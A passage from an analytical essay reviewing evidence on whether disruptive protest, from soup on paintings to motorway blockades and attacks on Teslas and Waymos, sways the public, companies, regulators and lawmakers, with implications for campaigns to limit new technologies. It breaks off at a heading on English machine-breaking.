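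### Soup on *Sunflowers*, powder on Stonehenge

On 14 October 2022, two Just Stop Oil activists threw tomato soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in the National Gallery in London. Glass protected the painting, but the soup damaged the frame. One of the activists, Phoebe Plummer, asked onlookers whether art was worth more than life. Mannoni counted 60 climate protests against artworks worldwide between May 2022 and August 2024, more of them in Italy than in any other country.

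The main argument for targets such as artworks is that they guarantee coverage. Just Stop Oil's spokesperson Alex de Koning told Energy Monitor that the group shut down half the oil terminals in south-east England in April 2022 but "received almost no media coverage". The soup protest, by contrast, made headlines around the world. De Koning concluded that a protest has to be controversial to get into the news. This is a campaigner's account, and in articles about climate activism from the following winter and spring, British newspapers gave protests against industry more space than protests against other targets. But that comparison leaves out protests that no newspaper reported, which were the ones de Koning was complaining about.

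Activists can also get this attention without doing much damage, since most choose paintings behind glass. The public seems to give them little credit for avoiding damage. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, Patterson and Mann asked 1,025 Americans in November 2022 how disruptive climate protests affected their support for climate action. Half the questions mentioned "damaging" art and half "pretending to damage" it, and the answers were similar. But both versions also mentioned blocking commuter traffic, which may have hidden a difference.

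In *On Art and the Limits of Dissent*, Araya López and Davis argue that activists have a reason beyond publicity for targeting artworks. They explain it in the University of Bristol's *Why climate activists keep targeting art galleries*, using terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death partly by revering things that will outlast them. An apparent attack on a masterpiece disturbs that comfort, and activists use the shock to draw a parallel with the destruction of nature. The theory may explain why people get so angry, but it does less to explain why that anger would lead them to oppose new oil licences.

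Critics reply that targeting a famous object draws attention to the object instead of the cause. On 19 June 2024, two Just Stop Oil activists sprayed orange cornflour on Stonehenge to demand that the next British government commit to phasing out fossil fuels by 2030. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the powder could harm the stones or the rare lichens growing on them. English Heritage, which manages the site, cleaned it off and found no visible damage. A general election was two weeks away, and the leaders of both main parties condemned the protest. Labour had already promised to stop issuing new oil and gas licences, so the protest gave a politician who shared some of the activists' goals a reason to denounce them.

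Bystanders also struggle to see why climate protesters should target a painting. Araya López and Davis, who have sometimes taken part in direct action, commissioned a poll in which 2,048 people judged 15 forms of climate protest. Respondents considered throwing food at paintings the least justifiable, even less so than sabotaging pipelines, damaging private jets or breaking the windows of companies that finance oil exploration, all of which do more physical harm. They apparently cared more about whether the target deserved the damage than about the cost of repairs.

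It is less clear that this disapproval damages the cause. In an October 2022 survey, Patterson and Mann found that 46% of Americans said disruptive protests such as blocking traffic and damaging art reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, while 13% said the protests increased it and 40% reported no effect. Mann told Yahoo News, in *Activist attacks on famous paintings decrease support for addressing climate change*, that people are "turned off" and become less likely to support the protesters' cause.

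The survey doesn't show that the protests reduced support, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and saying that a protest reduced their support is an easy way to express annoyance. Patterson and Mann also ran an experiment in which half the respondents answered the question about protests before saying whether fossil fuels endanger public health, and the other half answered it afterwards. Thinking about the protests first made no significant difference to their views on that danger. Support for climate policy could still have fallen, since the result concerns a belief about harm.

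Mannoni's Italian experiment came closer to testing this. A real news report about activists who threw soup at the *Mona Lisa* in January 2024 had no significant effect on whether people thought the government should protect the environment even if taxes rose. It also had no significant effect on how green a party they intended to vote for, or on whether they donated a one-euro bonus to an environmental organisation. The experiment could detect only medium or large effects, so a small loss of support remains possible.

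### Does a relevant target win more approval?

In autumn 2024, YouGov asked people in Britain to judge protests against a range of targets (*But what forms of climate protest would the public find acceptable?*).

| Form of climate protest | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating in a town square | 81% |
| Demonstrating outside senior politicians' homes | 43% |
| Disrupting a fossil fuel power plant | 26% |
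| Disrupting a coal mine | 23% |
| Blocking motorways | 11% |
| Stopping flights from taking off | 11% |
| Disrupting trains and buses | 10% |

Respondents found disrupting a power plant more than twice as acceptable as blocking a motorway. The difference may depend more on who is harmed than on how relevant the target is to the cause. Respondents were about equally opposed to disrupting aviation and disrupting buses and trains, although aviation pollutes far more. They apparently objected to stranding travellers. Disrupting even the most relevant targets had limited support. Earlier YouGov research found that 68% of Britons wanted the country to get less of its power from coal, but only 23% would accept disruption at a coal mine.

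Few experiments compare targets directly, and those that do don't show that relevant targets work better. In research by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene, people reacted the same way whether activists blockaded a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* summarises an online experiment in which British participants learned about activists who disrupted horse races, took sheep from farms or blocked KFC drive-through lanes. Most versions worsened attitudes to animals and reduced support for policies that protect them. The KFC blockade had the worst effects and the horse racing disruption the mildest.

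A blockade at KFC is clearly relevant to a campaign against killing animals for food, but it also inconveniences ordinary customers and implies that they are doing something wrong. A protest against horse racing criticizes fewer people, since most don't own racehorses. The activists also did different things at the three protests, so the target may not explain the difference in public reaction. If it does, protests against a technology that millions of people use every day would probably cause more resentment at a shop that sells it than at the factory that makes it.

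### Why Extinction Rebellion stopped blocking roads

On 1 January 2023 the British branch of Extinction Rebellion, which had blockaded central London in 2019, announced in a statement headed "We Quit" that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. Extinction Rebellion (2023) said that disruption had raised the alarm but that emissions were still rising. It blamed the financial system, the media and the government, and wanted to disrupt their "abuse of power" instead of the public's daily life.

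The group's second reason was to attract more people. Britain was passing stricter laws on protest, and many people can't risk being arrested. Extinction Rebellion promised to put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks", and called for 100,000 people to gather at Parliament on 21 April. Yaz Ashmawi, from the group's strategy team, later told Energy Monitor that targeting companies, media owners and political parties gave the group a better chance of reaching the numbers it needed.

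Social Change Lab surveyed 120 experts on social movements. 90% of them thought disruptive protests against the government were at least somewhat effective, and 50% thought the same of protests that target the public. The survey collected expert opinions and did not measure the protests' effects.

The results were mixed. About 90,000 people came to the April gathering, according to de Koning, but Ashmawi said the media had become much less interested in Extinction Rebellion's actions. British newspapers covered the group no more favorably in the four months after the statement than in the two months before it. The government did not set up the citizens' assembly the group wanted.

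Four years of disruption had already made Extinction Rebellion famous when it quit disruptive tactics. An unknown group that wants to restrict an unfamiliar technology would have to get attention some other way before it could count on drawing large crowds.

### What it costs a company to give in

Some protesters care more about making a company change course than about winning over the public. The political scientist Joseph Luders argues that a target weighs two costs. The disruption cost is what it would lose because of the protest, such as sales. The concession cost is what it would lose by doing what the protesters want. Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* sets out the four responses he predicts.

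| | Conceding is cheap | Conceding is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Disruption is cheap** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| **Disruption is expensive** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: switches between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Suppose campaigners want to get facial recognition cameras out of shops. They picket a supermarket chain that uses the cameras and the company that makes them, and the protests will cost each business £1 million over the next year (these figures are invented). Removing the cameras would cost the supermarket £300,000 in extra theft, so it saves £700,000 by giving in. The manufacturer would lose £20 million in sales if it withdrew the product, so it is £19 million better off putting up with the pickets.

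The supermarket saves money only if conceding ends the protests. If it thinks there is a one in four chance of that, perhaps because rival groups have different demands, the expected saving is £250,000. That is less than the £300,000 it would lose to extra theft without the cameras, so it keeps them.

Campaigners may still be able to influence the manufacturer through its customers. Each supermarket that drops the cameras reduces the manufacturer's sales, leaving it with less to lose by withdrawing the product. Once shops that account for £19.5 million of the £20 million in sales have left, withdrawal would cost only £500,000, and the same pickets could be enough to persuade the manufacturer.

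Luders developed the theory to explain how the American civil rights movement won concessions from hostile white communities. *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2010) argues that most white southerners preferred segregation but gained little money or political power from it. Local businesses could therefore be much easier to win concessions from than public opinion suggested. The manager of a Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, said that the sit-ins of 1960 had cost the store about $200,000 and halved its profits. The store eventually agreed to serve Black customers at its lunch counter, which was cheap by comparison.

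Turner and De Fazio think Luders underestimates emotion and ideology. They applied his model to Northern Ireland in 1968, where the civil rights movement wanted fair housing and equal votes for Catholics. William Craig, the home affairs minister, stood to lose a lot whether he conceded or resisted, so under the model he should have wavered. Instead he resisted throughout, lost his post and went on opposing the movement for years. A company founder who sincerely believes in a technology may be just as stubborn, even when compromise would do less damage to the company.

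The theory still implies that a firm that exists to build a new technology is usually the hardest target for campaigners to move, however relevant it is, because it has the most to lose by conceding. Even a museum can have a lot at stake. Apollo's *What do museums really think about climate protests?* reports that the British Museum signed a ten-year sponsorship deal with the oil company BP in December 2023, after years of protests against its links with the company.

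### Share prices and boycotts

In 2007, the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested whether protests worry a company's investors. They examined 342 protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990, and compared each company's share price with the price expected from its past performance and the wider market.

From 20 trading days before a protest to five days after it, share prices were about 1% lower than King and Soule expected. The shortfall was only 0.4% when they excluded protests that coincided with other company news, such as lay-offs or an earnings report. For the protest day and the day before it, the shortfall was 0.3%, or $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. Shareholders bear that loss, and it may be brief, since King and Soule measured only investors' first reactions.

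The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Share prices fell further when protesters complained about the treatment of workers or consumers, perhaps because investors expected trouble with people the business depends on. Environmental protests had no detectable extra effect. Share prices also fell further when newspaper reports were longer, but the number of protesters made no clear difference. Prices fell less for companies that had already received a lot of coverage, which suggests that investors respond to new information. A protest that reveals a hidden danger in a product may therefore hurt its maker more than one that repeats a familiar objection.

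King has also studied when boycotts win concessions, not just when they lower share prices. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) examines American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that major newspapers covered. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some kind of concession.

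Many of those concessions were small compared with a limit on a technology. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses, but it did not have to stop making any product. King also found that the choice of company affected both a boycott's media coverage and the share price, while demonstrations and celebrity endorsements increased only the coverage. He has since wondered whether boycotts have become too common to work. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he suggested that companies might now do better to "wait it out".

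### Campaigns against cages

Animal welfare groups choose targets that can afford to concede. The Humane League, an animal charity, first asks a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If the company refuses, the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 groups, threatens it with protests and bad publicity. Ideally, the company agrees in response to the threat, before the campaign begins. Buying cage-free eggs raises a retailer's costs but doesn't put it out of business, and the demand is specific enough for the company to know what will end the pressure.

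The Humane League says that about 80% of the British egg market is now cage-free, up from 50%. Animal Charity Evaluators considers protest a promising form of pressure in campaigns for such changes, but found no research that separates its effect from that of negotiation, petitions and advertising. It is also hard to isolate the effect of protest on the Grand National, a British horse race that the group Animal Rising disrupted in 2023. Within a year, the organisers changed several rules to protect the horses, although people who were more aware of the protest had at first held worse attitudes to animals. The protest may have influenced the organisers without winning the public's approval, but they also had their own reasons to prevent more horse deaths.

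The closest equivalent for a technology limit would be a campaign that persuades hospitals, schools or shops to promise not to buy a product. Such promises can shrink the market, and a government may find it easier to ban something that large buyers have already given up. Until a ban takes effect, buyers can legally break their promises.

### Burning Teslas and robotaxis

In early 2025, people protested outside showrooms of the electric car company Tesla in the United States and Europe. They objected to the work of its chief executive, Elon Musk, who was cutting federal agencies and jobs for President Trump. The organisers of the "Tesla Takedown" urged people to sell their Tesla cars and shares, and called for peaceful protest. Other people set fire to Tesla cars, chargers and dealerships.

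Tesla delivered about 337,000 cars in the first quarter of 2025, 13% fewer than a year earlier. The protests can't account for the whole drop. Tesla was refitting its factories for a new version of its best-selling model, competition was growing, and Musk's politics had put off some buyers before the showroom protests began. Deliveries reached a record in the third quarter, when American buyers were rushing to use a tax credit that was about to expire.

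In April, Musk told investors that he would spend much less time on government work, and he left at the end of May. Protesters could reasonably claim to have added to the pressure, but the law already limited his position to 130 days a year. Stepping back also did Tesla little harm, since its shareholders wanted his attention. Officials reacted to the arson by siding with the company. Trump displayed Teslas at the White House and promised to buy one, and Attorney General Pam Bondi called the attacks domestic terrorism. No restriction on Tesla's technology followed, and the organisers had not asked for one. In June the company launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas.

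In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that wanted limits on driverless cars, began placing traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, which made them stop until someone removed the cone. California's utilities regulator was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. The tactic was cheap, harmless and aimed directly at the technology, and it attracted international coverage. In August the regulator approved the expansion by three votes to one.

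That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and the company's failure to disclose everything about the crash. The suspension did limit the technology, but it followed an injury and a dispute over evidence, and Waymo could still operate. The activists may have made officials more alert to the cars' faults, though the August vote gives little sign of it.

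Attacks on Waymo's cars have achieved even less. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned one in February 2024, with no stated demand. In June 2025 people burned at least five in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Waymo suspended its service in part of the city, then resumed it and opened in Atlanta the same month. The company had about 1,500 vehicles and could replace the ones it lost, but giving up driverless cars would have meant giving up its whole business. California passed a law in 2024 that lets police report driverless cars' traffic violations to the regulator, but that law addressed the complaint that officers had no driver to ticket.

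### Protests at private homes

A protest at an executive's house puts pressure on a decision-maker, but it also affects their family and neighbours. In YouGov's survey, Britons were more accepting of demonstrations outside senior politicians' homes than of disruption at a power plant. However, YouGov asked about a demonstration rather than a blockade, and executives may get more sympathy than politicians because they don't run for office.

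In August 2023 Greenpeace activists covered the Yorkshire house of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in black fabric to oppose new oil drilling. The family was away and nobody was hurt, but news coverage soon turned to how the activists had got past security, and the government kept its drilling policy.

Intimidation can make a target give in without leading to any restriction on others. For several years, animal rights activists harassed a family in Staffordshire that bred guinea pigs for laboratories, and in 2004 they stole a relative's remains from a churchyard. The next year, the family announced that it would stop breeding the animals. Laboratories could still buy guinea pigs elsewhere, and animal research remained legal.

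Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a British campaign to close the research company Huntingdon Life Sciences, targeted the company's employees and business partners. Its tactics included firebombing employees' cars. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, the violence seemed to frighten some firms into cutting their ties with the company. This fits Luders's theory, since those firms could find other clients and so lost little by conceding. Huntingdon survived, the press turned strongly against the activists, and many of them were prosecuted.

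Intimidation also led supporters of animal research to organize. In early 2006, after threats against people connected with a new animal laboratory in Oxford, a 16-year-old founded a group called Pro-Test, and hundreds of people marched through the city to defend the laboratory. Researchers who had been afraid to speak publicly joined them, and the university finished the building. The marchers may have supported animal research all along, but the threats gave them a reason to say so in public. AI executives have become targets too, and the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was attacked. Becoming the victim of a crime may greatly change how the public sees an executive known mainly for running a powerful company.

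## Do governments respond with policy or with repression?

Governments have responded with both policy and repression, sometimes to the same campaign. Studies of lawmaking suggest that protest helps most when a movement already has allies in office or public opinion on its side. In licensing, protest has delayed projects where regulators had wide discretion. In Britain, disruptive protest gave ministers a reason to pass harsher protest laws, and judges have since sentenced activists to years in prison.

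### What officials notice besides polls

A poll measures how many people favour a limit, but usually not how much they care. Giving up a Saturday to march takes more effort than answering a pollster, so a large turnout suggests that many people might also vote or donate over the issue. Violence can weaken this signal, because a few militants may represent only themselves.

In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, Belgian politicians responded most to large, united crowds. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, gave 1,003 local politicians scenarios that varied in how peaceful and large a protest was and how easily they could act on its demand. The politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. Leuschner argues that politicians respond to protests they expect their own voters to support.

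Protest can also threaten officials' jobs. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) describes a study of local protests and every congressional election from 1960 to 1990. Liberal protests encouraged Democratic challengers to run, but conservative protests did not have the same effect on Republicans. An incumbent might therefore have reason to worry about a protest even if polls in the district haven't moved.

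Protest can also put pressure on governments by creating administrative work. A blockade ties up police officers, and formal objections require a regulator to hold hearings and write replies. Officials may make a concession just to end the extra work.

Protest can draw officials' attention without producing the law that protesters want. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, tracked 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention parliament and the government gave an issue. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) estimates that each additional demonstration led to 0.8% more discussion in ministerial meetings and 1% more laws on the subject. Those laws could include ones that the protesters oppose. The fund pays for disruptive climate activism, so it has an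 interest in favourable results.

### Antiwar protest and votes in Congress

The best-known evidence that extreme protest moves legislators comes from the Vietnam War. McAdam and Su (2002), in *The War at Home*, compared protests reported in the *New York Times* with congressional votes on the war between 1965 and 1973. After protests in which demonstrators used violence or damaged property, Congress voted on the war less often, but its votes were more likely to favor peace. After large demonstrations, Congress voted on the war more often but was less likely to favor peace.

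This complicates the arguments both for and against disruption. If protest worked mainly by signaling public feeling, large demonstrations should have won votes and violence should have lost them. But a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more victories. To use invented figures, suppose Congress would normally hold ten votes on the war and the peace side would win four. If violent protests reduced the number of votes to four and the peace side won three, its success rate would rise from 40% to 75% even though it won one fewer vote. Leaders may also have postponed particular kinds of vote while protests were violent, which would change the success rate without changing any legislator's mind.

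The Climate Emergency Fund concludes from the study that winning concrete outcomes requires "a more direct exertion of power". That conclusion is too strong, because the pace of voting also slowed. The result also concerns violence and property damage, so it does not show what a peaceful blockade would achieve. The Vietnam War was a far more immediate grievance than most people have against a new technology, because American soldiers were dying and the government was drafting young men to fight.

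### Did protest produce environmental laws?

The sociologist Jon Agnone examined environmental protest and federal legislation in the United States between 1960 and 1998. According to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, his 2007 paper found that each protest raised the likelihood of pro-environmental legislation by 1.2%. Public opinion also had an effect, which was larger when protest was frequent. Agnone calls this amplification, meaning that protest reminds legislators of what the public already wants. Lobbying and other institutional advocacy had little effect.

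The effect of a single protest was small. *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (University of Washington, 2004) describes an earlier version of the research, which covered 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994, or about 11.6 a year. If the 1.2% is a proportional increase, one more protest would add about 0.14 of a law, so it would take about seven protests to add one law. The same version found that Congress passed the overwhelming majority of these laws in election years, which fits the idea that legislators were thinking about voters.

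In contrast, *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation* (Olzak and Soule, 2009) found no direct effect of protest on the passage of environmental laws between 1961 and 1990, nearly the same period. Activity through institutional channels did lead to more congressional hearings. The two studies may differ partly because Olzak and Soule also took hearings into account. If protest leads to hearings and hearings lead to laws, a model that includes hearings can understate protest's influence. Agnone's result may overstate it, since growing concern about pollution could have produced both the protests and the laws.

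Reviews that cover many movements look more encouraging. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a 2010 review by Amenta and colleagues in which 50 of 54 movements had some positive influence on policy, but the fund acknowledges that many of these movements were unusually large. The review also found that movements had more difficulty influencing military matters and issues where a lot of money or political power was at stake. A technology that a government considers vital to its economy or army would be one of these harder issues.

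### Protest without allies

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest*, tested whether protest by American movements changed policy directly, indirectly by first winning over politicians or the public, or only when it coincided with support from either. Giugni counted protests by the environmental, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995, then compared each year's total with policy changes the following year. The policy measures were environmental and defence spending, nuclear power's share of electricity production, and construction permits for nuclear plants.

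Protest alone had no detectable effect in the direction the movements wanted, and more peace protests were followed by higher defence spending. Giugni also found no sign that protest shifted public opinion. Environmental spending did tend to rise after years in which many protests coincided with supportive statements by politicians, and nuclear power's share of electricity tended to fall after years that combined antinuclear protests with public opposition to new plants. But no combination reduced the number of construction permits, which is the measure closest to a technology limit.

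These results are fragile. Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations for each test and did not control for other influences. He ran 25 tests for joint effects and counted results as significant if they had up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. Two or three would be expected to pass that threshold even if protest had no effect. Six passed, one of them in the wrong direction. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could also have caused both the protests and the drop in nuclear output.

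Giugni found that neither donations to election campaigns nor growth in movements' membership had a detectable effect on policy, so the results do not favour quieter methods. They fit Agnone's idea that protest works best when public opinion is already favourable. A movement could also succeed in ways that such data would not show, for instance by preventing a budget cut.

### Rain on Tax Day

A large rally may influence a legislator, or it may take place where the movement was already strong. In *Do Political Protests Matter* (2011, published as a journal article in 2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used rainfall to separate these possibilities, as Wasow did for the riots of 1968. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement for lower taxes and smaller government, which held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline.

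Fewer people attended where it rained. The researchers accounted for how likely rain was in each place and checked that rainy and dry counties had similar populations and voting histories.

Representatives from districts where rain had reduced attendance at the rallies voted less conservatively, by about two of the 24 votes that a conservative group used to rate them in a year. Larger rallies also increased the Republican vote in the 2010 elections, by an estimated 7 to 15 votes for each protester.

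This is the strongest evidence in this literature that protest causes legislators to change their behaviour, and it suggests how. The effect was slightly larger in 2010 than in 2009. If legislators had treated crowd size only as information about public opinion, the effect should have faded as better information arrived. Bigger rallies also led to more donations, more active members and larger protests later. The researchers conclude that the rallies helped people meet and form local groups, which kept up the pressure.

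The evidence supports gathering a crowd, but it does not show what a blockade would do. The Tea Party held lawful rallies and mostly supported Republican candidates, which gave the Republican Party a clear reason to welcome it. Opponents of a technology may find that no major party has a similar reason to welcome them. If risky tactics keep newcomers away, a campaign that escalates could also lose the kind of local groups that made the Tea Party rallies effective.

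### Protests against hydroelectric licences

Licensing is closer to the decisions that campaigners for technology limits want to influence. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) studied 778 applications for American hydroelectric licences between 1987 and 2019. Environmentalists and fishing groups opposed many of the projects because dams and turbines can kill fish and damage rivers. A federal agency issues the licences, but the state must first certify that the project meets its water standards, so it can delay the project, block it or attach conditions.

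Grandy and Hiatt asked whether the result depended on regulators' discretion, meaning their freedom to interpret and apply the law. They counted and weighted state laws that protect private property from regulation, treating more such laws as a sign of less discretion. They then looked for applications that had attracted both formal objections from activists and a protest reported in a newspaper. They call these protests "radical", but their definition would include a lawful march, which is much milder than what most research on radical flanks means by the word.

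The outcome was mainly delay. Regulators eventually licensed 88% of the projects, while 5% were withdrawn or rejected and 7% were still waiting when the study ended. Grandy and Hiatt therefore used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens the wait for a licence. When objections were combined with protest, the expected wait was 90% longer where discretion was high (*b* = 0.641) and 33% shorter where it was low (*b* = −0.401). Each coefficient *b* multiplies the expected wait by *e* to the power *b*, so 0.641 multiplies it by about 1.9.

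| | High discretion | Low discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 592 | 187 |
| Effect of formal objections | No detectable effect | Delay |
| Effect of combining objections with protest | 90% longer | 33% shorter |
| Change from the average wait of 1,695 days | 1,526 days more | 560 days less |

Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who takes the blame. A regulator with wide discretion is responsible for its decision, so protesters can damage its reputation by calling the decision careless or biased. The regulator can ease the pressure by negotiating with the moderates, whose demands are easier to meet. A regulator with little discretion can reply that it is only applying the law. Elected politicians, who wrote that law, can then use the protests to portray the whole movement as extreme.

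The delay under high discretion is the more convincing result. It also appeared when Grandy and Hiatt measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved, reasoning that each agency has less freedom when it shares a decision. But contentious projects may both attract protests and take longer for technical reasons, and slow applications give protesters more time to organise.

The evidence that protest speeds up licensing under low discretion is weaker. About 12% of all applications faced both tactics at some point. If that share was similar in both groups, the finding rests on little more than 20 applications. The 33% also leaves out part of the effect of adding a protest, because the model estimates a separate effect for the number of protests. That estimate pointed towards delay but was too imprecise to be informative. Grandy and Hiatt did get similar results when they compared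 applications with and without protests among only those that faced formal objections. Overall, the evidence that protest did not help under low discretion is stronger than the evidence that it reliably backfired.

### What this means for other licences

Before protesting, opponents of a licensed technology would need to find out what the regulator is allowed to consider. If the law requires it to approve any product that passes a fixed list of safety tests, the regulator can't add a test in response to a blockade. Opponents might stop the approval with a formal objection showing that the product failed a test, but a campaign for stricter tests should target the legislature.

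If the regulator can weigh the public interest more broadly, protest is more likely to succeed, particularly when a moderate group is also making a specific request. The regulator might refuse to shut down an industry but agree to an independent inspection or a smaller site. Companies can also offer concessions. In a further analysis, Grandy and Hiatt found that protest hindered licensing less when hydroelectric firms addressed the concerns of regulators and moderate groups early.

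The value of delay depends on the technology. A hydroelectric licence lasts 30 to 50 years, so a developer may tolerate waiting four more years. The same delay could amount to a ban on a product that will be obsolete in three years. If a technology needs no licence, campaigners have no application to delay and must first persuade legislators to create a licensing system.

Other resistance to individual projects has had mixed results. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a 2020 study by Temper and colleagues, which covered several hundred disputes over fossil fuel projects. In that study, 28% of coal projects were cancelled or delayed, and 39% of contested pipelines were stopped, suspended or lost important investors. Some of these projects would have failed anyway for lack of money, so the figures overstate what resistance achieved. Nuclear siting and approvals of genetically modified crops are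 closer comparisons for technologies that people fear.

### Britain's protest laws

The British government responded to disruptive climate protest partly by making it legally riskier. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 put the old offence of public nuisance into statute, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and allowed courts to imprison people for blocking a road. The Public Order Act 2023 created offences of "locking on" (attaching oneself to a person, object or building to cause disruption), tunnelling, and interfering with key national infrastructure such as major roads and oil facilities. It also let courts restrict what repeat protesters may do.

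In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison and four other activists to four years each. They had planned the M25 blockades of November 2022, partly by recruiting volunteers on a video call, and a jury had convicted them of conspiring to cause a public nuisance. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years and the others' to between two and a half and three years. It rejected appeals by ten other activists, including the two who had thrown soup at *Sunflowers*.

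Whether the public supports such penalties depends on the question. In a 2023 survey, Berglund and colleagues asked about the right punishment for "non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road". Prison was chosen by 29%, a minor punishment or none by 39%, and alternatives such as a large fine or community service by 25%. But in a 2024 YouGov survey about the Just Stop Oil sentences, most people thought the activists deserved jail.

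The wording probably explains much of this difference. Respondents in 2023 answered the question about punishment before they saw any mention of Just Stop Oil, so they had to imagine a typical protester. Respondents in 2024 were judging members of an unpopular group whom a court had already convicted. A government can therefore win support for harsh treatment of particular activists even if the public would reject the same penalty as a general rule.

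### Did protest cause these laws?

Just Stop Oil cannot have caused the 2022 Act, because the government introduced the bill in March 2021, a year before the group's first blockades. Extinction Rebellion's protests in 2019 are a more plausible influence. In a February 2022 YouGov survey, 35% of the public already thought the policing of protest was not strict enough, while 16% thought it too strict. The bill's proposals to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads had 63% support.

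Much of the 2023 Act also predates Just Stop Oil. In late 2021, after the group Insulate Britain had repeatedly blocked motorways, ministers tried to amend the first bill to ban locking on. The House of Lords rejected the ban in January 2022, and the government put it in a new bill that May. By then Just Stop Oil was blockading oil depots, and ministers could cite the group as proof that the police needed more power.

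Disruptive protest therefore probably contributed to the laws, though ministers used Just Stop Oil mainly to justify measures they already wanted. The group more directly influenced regulations that the government made in June 2023, partly in response to its slow marches through traffic. The regulations let police restrict protests that caused "more than minor" disruption. The courts later ruled that ministers had exceeded their powers.

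Berglund and colleagues say that Just Stop Oil may have been "somewhat" counterproductive in this respect, but think it unfair to blame activists for their own repression. Campaigners still have to take repression into account, whoever is to blame. Police used the new powers mainly against Just Stop Oil, but the laws apply to every movement. In November 2025 the government proposed adding life sciences sites, including animal research laboratories, to the infrastructure that the 2023 Act protects. Campaigners against other technologies can face restrictions that climate protest helped ministers justify.

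### Just Stop Oil's claimed victory

When Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, it said its original demand had become government policy. This was largely true. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising not to license new oil and gas fields, and it kept that position in office. The policy did not cancel existing licences, so companies could continue to extract oil and gas from the North Sea.

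Just Stop Oil had demanded an end to new oil and gas licences before Labour adopted the policy, and its protests probably helped draw attention to the issue. But Labour had other reasons to adopt it. The International Energy Agency said in 2021 that a path to net zero emissions left no need for new oil and gas fields, and environmental organisations had long lobbied for a ban. Denmark stopped offering new licences in 2020 without a campaign like Just Stop Oil's. Labour's leaders also distanced themselves from the group, calling it "pathetic". The Conservatives' defeat, which allowed Labour to carry out the policy, had many causes unrelated to oil.

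The licence ban has lasted, with some loosening. In November 2025 the government confirmed that it would not license exploration in new areas, but said it would allow some new production linked to existing fields. Berglund and colleagues described the ban as continuing in February 2026. The Conservatives and the right-wing party Reform UK want more drilling, so the policy may not survive a change of government.

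### The Dutch motorway blockades

On 9 September 2023, the Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion began daily blockades of the A12 motorway in The Hague, near parliament. It wanted an end to fossil fuel subsidies, which are mostly tax breaks. The government estimated them that month at roughly €40 to €46 billion a year. Police used water cannon and detained thousands of people, but released most without charge.

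On 10 October the lower house of parliament asked the government to prepare options for phasing out the subsidies, and Extinction Rebellion suspended the blockades. Given the timing, the protests probably influenced parliament. They had kept the subject in the news for a month, and policing them was a continuing burden. But several parties already wanted to cut the subsidies, a general election was six weeks away, and new estimates had just shown how large the subsidies were.

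Parliament also conceded very little. Asking for options required almost nothing of it and ended the daily disruption, whereas removing the tax breaks would have raised costs for industry and airlines. The protesters helped put the problem on the formal agenda but did not secure a commitment to a solution.

The far-right Party for Freedom came first in the November election, and activists returned to the A12 early in 2024. The coalition that took office that July did not adopt a general phase-out of the subsidies.

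## Did disruptive protest limit earlier technologies?

Disruptive protest probably helped to limit nuclear power in West Germany and genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. In both cases the protesters also benefited from courts, political parties or supermarkets that could block the technology, and from events outside their control. Several countries gave up nuclear power after campaigns with hardly any disruption. English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century did not win any law against the machines, though one wave of attacks may have slowed the spread of one type.

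| | Machine-breaking in England | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactics** | Smashing machines, arson | Site occupations, marches, lawsuits, some violence | Crop destruction, pressure on supermarkets, lobbying |
| **Limit won** | No law, possibly slower adoption | Cancelled plants, a five-year gap in West German construction licences | No new EU approvals from late 1998 to 2004 |
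| **Rival explanations** | Cheap labour, poor early machines | Rising costs, weak demand, accidents | Mad cow disease, no benefit to shoppers |
| **Durability** | Gone by the 1850s | Lasting in some countries, reversed in others | Still very little GM farming, but large imports of GM animal feed |

### Machine-breaking in England

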